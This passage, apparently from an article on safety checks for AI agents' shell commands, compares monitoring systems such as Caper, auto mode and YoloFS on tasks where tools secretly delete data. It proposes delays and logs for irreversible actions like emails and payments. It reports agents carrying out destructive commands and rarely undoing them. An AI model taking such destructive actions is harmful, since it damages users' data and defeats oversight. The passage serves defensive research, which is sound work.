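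A check like this can find harm that the text of a command doesn't reveal. For example, "make clean" usually deletes temporary files, but a project can define it to delete the source code too. The team built 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking tool secretly deleted or overwrote something, and paired each with a version in which the tool was harmless.

| System | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
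|---|---|---|
| No check | 71.6% | – |
| Auto mode | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| YoloFS (the agent reviews its own changes) | 35.3% | – |
| Caper's model without the report | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| Caper | 7.8% | 1.0% |

The auto mode figure is for Anthropic's design with an OpenAI model as the classifier, so it doesn't measure the product customers use. The tasks also favor Caper, because the harm was hidden where a check on text doesn't examine. Caper's advantage was smaller on SABER, a benchmark from another team, where 6.7% of tasks ended in harm with Caper and 14.8% with auto mode.

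YoloFS shows the agent what it has changed and lets it undo the changes. In 36 of the 102 dangerous runs, the agent undid nothing, and 33 of those 36 runs ended in harm. An agent that judged a command reasonable may still judge it reasonable after seeing the result, which is a good reason to have a separate model decide whether to undo it.

Caper took a median of 3.2 seconds to approve a command, and the sandbox added about half a second. Caper covers only shell commands and can reverse only changes inside the sandbox. It couldn't reverse the clean-up agent's deletions, which happen at the database service, so the shop would need delayed deletion there.

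Some actions can't be undone by any of these methods, because their effects are outside the shop's control:

| Action | What the shop can do afterwards | What it can't reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Sending an email | Send a correction | People have read the original |
| Making a payment | Ask for the money back | The recipient may refuse or have disappeared |
| Revealing a password | Replace the password | Someone may already have copied the data it protected |

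The shop has to put the delay before these actions. For example, it could hold every email in an outbox for an hour so that a monitor or an engineer has time to cancel it. Urgent messages would then need a separate route that requires a person's approval.

Restoring a snapshot can even lead the agent to repeat an action of this kind. If the agent emails customers at noon and the shop then restores its database to how it was at 11 o'clock, the record of the email disappears, and the agent may send it again. The shop should keep its log of sent messages and payments outside the database it restores, and have the agent check that log before it sends anything.
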